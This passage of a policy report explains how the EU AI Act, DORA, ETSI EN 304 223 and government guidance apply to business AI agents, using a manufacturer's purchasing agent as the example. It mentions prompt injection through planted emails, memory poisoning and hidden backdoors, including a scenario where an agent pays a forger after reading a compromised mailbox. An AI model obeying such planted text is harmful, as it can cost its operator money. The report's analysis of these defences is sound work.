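The manufacturer could fairly defend using the feed on the grounds that companies have always chosen vendors using imperfect information, and that it can't ask every vendor for permission to use a credit rating. Those grounds are a weaker defence of leaving a vendor unable to discover or correct a false rating. The finance director can accept the loss of the manufacturer's own £10,000, but has no authority to accept a lost order on the vendor's behalf. The manufacturer should therefore list harm to vendors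 separately in the register and try to reduce it. When a bad rating pauses an order, staff could tell the vendor why and give it a week to send evidence, such as recent accounts, before buying elsewhere.

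## What laws and standards require

A finance director can accept the loss of the company's own money but cannot waive its duties under binding laws such as the EU's AI Act. Technical standards, official guidance and private catalogues of controls are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes them compulsory. Even when a document is voluntary, an insurer or a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

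Duties under the AI Act depend on whether a company is a "provider" or a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Operators are usually deployers. But according to *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an operator that builds its own agent on a rented model may be the agent's provider. The model developer's compliance work does not cover that agent.

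### Whether the AI Act covers an ordinary business agent

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions broad enough to include them. The requirements for an agent therefore depend on its purpose, and most of the rules on data and protection against attacks apply only to "high-risk" systems.

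A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I of the Act) or because its intended purpose falls within a listed area (Annex III). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

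An agent that compares quotations and pays invoices fits none of these. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the company-risk feed rates companies. A sole-trader vendor would be a harder case, because rating the business also means rating a person. The recruitment tool David C described would be high-risk, since it scores job applicants.

The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. Under these guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a human is involved, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve the agent's choices. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, notes that companies must assess a team of agents as a whole. Splitting an agent in two to satisfy the Rule of Two may make it safer, but it would not change its legal class. The Act exempts some systems that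 fall within a listed area but pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment and register the system.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules. The manufacturer still has to help its staff understand AI, and the agent may have to tell vendors' employees that they are dealing with a machine. Neither duty requires anyone to check where the agent's data came from.

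### The new dates

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start applying in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
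| Rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas | Providers, suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | Providers, suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A software company that sells its first hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting those rules. But agents rarely stay unchanged for long, and the regulation does not specify whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

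### Data and attacks

Article 10, in the European Commission's amended text, covers the datasets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Providers must manage how they collect data, where it comes from, and how they label and clean it. They must look for harmful biases and identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

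These rules do not cover the emails and web pages that an agent reads during use. Article 26 partly covers these inputs by requiring deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. A forged invoice can still be relevant, so this duty does not require deployers to check that data is authentic.

The wording also gives companies an odd incentive to exercise less control over their agents' inputs. A company that limits its agent to an allow list of sources clearly controls the input data, while one that lets its agent browse the open web can argue that it controls nothing and so has no duty. A regulator could reply that giving an agent access to the open web is itself a decision about its inputs, but the article does not resolve this.

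Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short to trace a poisoned note that an agent saved a year earlier.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article does not mention prompt injection, but an outsider who redirects an agent by email is trying to alter its outputs, so the general rule should apply. It should also apply to poisoning of an agent's memory, although the article describes data poisoning only in terms of training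 data.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and requires only an "appropriate" level of protection. Measured success rates depend heavily on the test and the attacker, so a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about what is appropriate. A provider can reduce this uncertainty by meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. A product that complies with that act also meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the provider's declaration under the act covers them.

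### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25 determines when responsibility moves from one company to another. An operator becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the manufacturer used a general office assistant to rank job applicants, it could take on all of a provider's duties.

The original provider must then help. Since the 2026 changes, the article specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

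The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must set out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation made breaches of these duties subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The agreement rule exempts suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the product is a general-purpose model. Without this exemption, many volunteers would stop sharing software. But the exemption also covers many of the free agent tools whose authors are hardest to identify, so providers have to investigate those tools themselves.

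### Disclosure of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them. Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, following an official template. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. The summaries published so far rarely let an operator check a particular source. Article 53 also requires developers to give more technical documentation to companies that build systems on their models. A company that buys a finished agent has to ask the agent's supplier for this documentation.

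Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has similarly required developers that offer generative AI to the public in California to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law can also apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers the result to the public. It would not apply to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer's agent serves only its own staff.

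### Outsourced technology in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers outside technology services in general, so it applies to an agent whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. DORA's definition of these services includes data services, so a bank's subscription to a company-risk feed would probably count.

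A financial firm must investigate a technology supplier before signing a contract and keep a register of all such contracts. Each contract must include certain terms, such as the supplier's duty to help during incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. The firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties however much it outsources.

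The detailed rules under DORA also require firms to keep an inventory of the residual technology risks they have accepted, with a justification for each, and to review it at least once a year. Firms must also decide who may accept a risk above the firm's tolerance. The manufacturer's entry for its company-risk feed would meet most of these requirements, although no law requires the manufacturer to write one.

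### The status of the ETSI standard

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a European Standard, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard covers AI models and systems, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research and never deploy. A company can follow it voluntarily, and a customer can require it in a contract. ETSI has also published a method for assessing whether a company conforms.

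Following EN 304 223 does not prove compliance with the AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a standard becomes "harmonised" when the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. Regulators then presume that high-risk systems following that standard meet the corresponding legal requirements. EN 304 223 lists the Act only as background reading and has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's articles, so a provider should not expect it to give this presumption of compliance.

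### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate led the guidance on agents from the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance creates no legal duties, but it recommends limiting agents' autonomy and access, using several layers of defence and managing agents' risks within an organisation's existing security framework.

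Singapore has two voluntary documents on AI agents. IMDA's framework, updated in May 2026, covers agent governance broadly, including accountability and human oversight. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*, followed on 17 June after a public consultation and is narrower. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the addendum addresses threats to agents' security, but not fairness, transparency or the use of AI to commit scams. The firm also explains that a company renting a finished agent can use the addendum to map, for example by taint tracing, where an attack could enter, and then ask its vendor about specific weaknesses and controls.

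In the United States, NIST is adapting its general security controls to AI. Federal agencies must use its catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and many companies use it voluntarily. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "overlays", which select and adjust controls from the catalogue for a particular technology. One of the five proposed overlays covers single agents, and another covers agents that work together. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents, and the following month it launched an initiative on agent standards.

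An operator can start without an overlay because the catalogue already has controls for recording the provenance of systems and their data, assessing suppliers and checking the validity of inputs. These controls are general, so the operator has to work out what makes a paragraph of free text a valid input.

### A private catalogue

Companies often work from a private catalogue that combines many laws and standards into one list. One such catalogue, the Secure Controls Framework, has 1,534 controls. Its control on *Data Pipeline & Input Integrity* calls for mechanisms to validate, sanitise and monitor all of an agent's data inputs and retrieval pipelines, to ensure provenance and prevent injection, manipulation and theft of data.

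An auditor could use this control to ask whether the manufacturer checks what its agent reads. But validation and sanitisation cannot establish provenance, and the control includes no rule for handling sources of unknown origin. A company could meet the control by installing a filter and still not know who wrote anything in its retrieval store.

### The documents compared

| Document and status | Provenance | Supplier checks | Input checks | Recorded residual risk |
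|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (law, from December 2027) | Origin of training, validation and testing data | Written agreements, except with most open-source suppliers | Protection against attacks; relevance of inputs the deployer controls | The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| DORA (law for EU financial firms) | No rule specific to AI data | Investigation, register and set contract terms | General rules on data security | Inventory of accepted risks, with reasons and a yearly review |
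| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary standard) | Source and date of public training data | Due diligence on components and providers | Checks and sanitisation, depending on access to the data | Written justification for poorly documented components |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents (advice) | Mainly in the separate 2025 guidance, *AI Data Security* | Registry of approved components and versions | Validation, sanitisation and injection filters | Part of existing risk management |
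| Singapore's framework and addendum (advice) | Disclosure of how a bought agent handles data; taint tracing | Contract terms and questions for vendors | Input and output validation | Repeated decisions on whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
| NIST SP 800-53 (compulsory for US federal agencies) | Records for systems, components and data | Regular supplier assessments | Validity checks | A senior official accepts the risk before the system runs |
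| Secure Controls Framework, input control (private) | A stated goal | Outside this control | Validation, sanitisation and monitoring | Outside this control |

The binding AI rules on provenance mostly cover training data, which operators seldom see. For the data an agent reads while it runs, operators have to rely on voluntary documents. The most precise rule on accepted risks is in DORA, a financial law that was not written for AI. The manufacturer could reasonably take its supplier checks from ETSI, its input checks from the Five Eyes guidance and its yearly review from DORA.

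The AI Act's test for residual risk is the potential harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than the provider's losses. A provider therefore can't justify a danger to job applicants by showing that it falls within the provider's own risk limits.

### How responsibility is divided

ETSI assigns duties to developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control permissions for data and protect its integrity. One company can have several of these roles. The data firm is the custodian of its ratings, while the manufacturer is the custodian of its own retrieval store, and also a developer if it builds or adapts the agent.

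If a developer finds a security threat that it cannot resolve, ETSI requires it to tell the operator, who must tell the users. For example, a developer that knows its model is vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning that it sometimes obeys planted text, must tell the operator, who then has to plan for it.

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a forger after reading an email from Norvik's compromised mailbox. Norvik failed to secure its mailbox, and the model's developer sold a model that can mistake data for instructions. The payment software's supplier may have provided a check on new accounts that nobody switched on. The manufacturer gave the agent permission to pay, and only the manufacturer could have limited that permission. It would normally bear the loss first, though contracts may let it recover some of the money from the others.

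### Defects that an operator cannot see

Operators object that the law should not hold them responsible for defects they cannot find, such as a hidden backdoor. A model's developer may also have good reasons to keep its training data private, such as protecting trade secrets.

The problem is worse for agents that choose services as they work. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes an agent that calls an outside web service during a task. The agent's provider can't sign a written agreement with a service that the agent has not yet chosen, and the service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

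Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts. The provider of a high-risk system would ask its direct suppliers, who would ask their own suppliers. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, but the exclusion wouldn't apply if their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. If a supplier won't share secrets with customers, a regulator or a trusted third party could check them instead.

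This would save a weather website from having to answer questionnaires about hiring software. But it would leave the provider responsible for services that have no obligations to it, and a chain of contracts stops working at the first supplier that refuses to answer. Many suppliers would also have a reason to routinely exclude high-risk uses. Schnurr accepts that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most, and that regulators may need other mechanisms. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

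The case for holding operators responsible is that they choose the agent, benefit from it and decide what it may do. A vendor who loses an order because of a false rating can identify the manufacturer, but probably not the author of a planted news story. If operators could escape responsibility by blaming a hidden defect, they would have less reason to ask suppliers about defects.

Much of the disagreement arises because people treat finding a defect and limiting its effects as one duty. Suppose 400 companies use the same tool, and a thorough search for hidden defects costs €50,000. The supplier needs to search only once, whereas the companies would spend €20 million searching separately. A payment cap might cost each company €500 to set up, and the supplier can't do this for them because it doesn't know how much each can afford to lose. It makes sense to hold suppliers responsible for the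 search and operators responsible for the cap.

The AI Act limits deployers' duties on input data and logs to what they control, and ETSI ties a company's data checks to its access to the data. DORA is stricter because it keeps financial firms responsible for everything, but it also gives them legal backing when they demand audits and information. Operators outside finance often lack both this duty and the bargaining power to make such demands.

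Limiting an agent's effects does not always work. Payments can be capped, but an agent that rejects job applicants can harm many people without breaking any spending limit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider that can't complete this inventory should not use the agent for a high-risk purpose.
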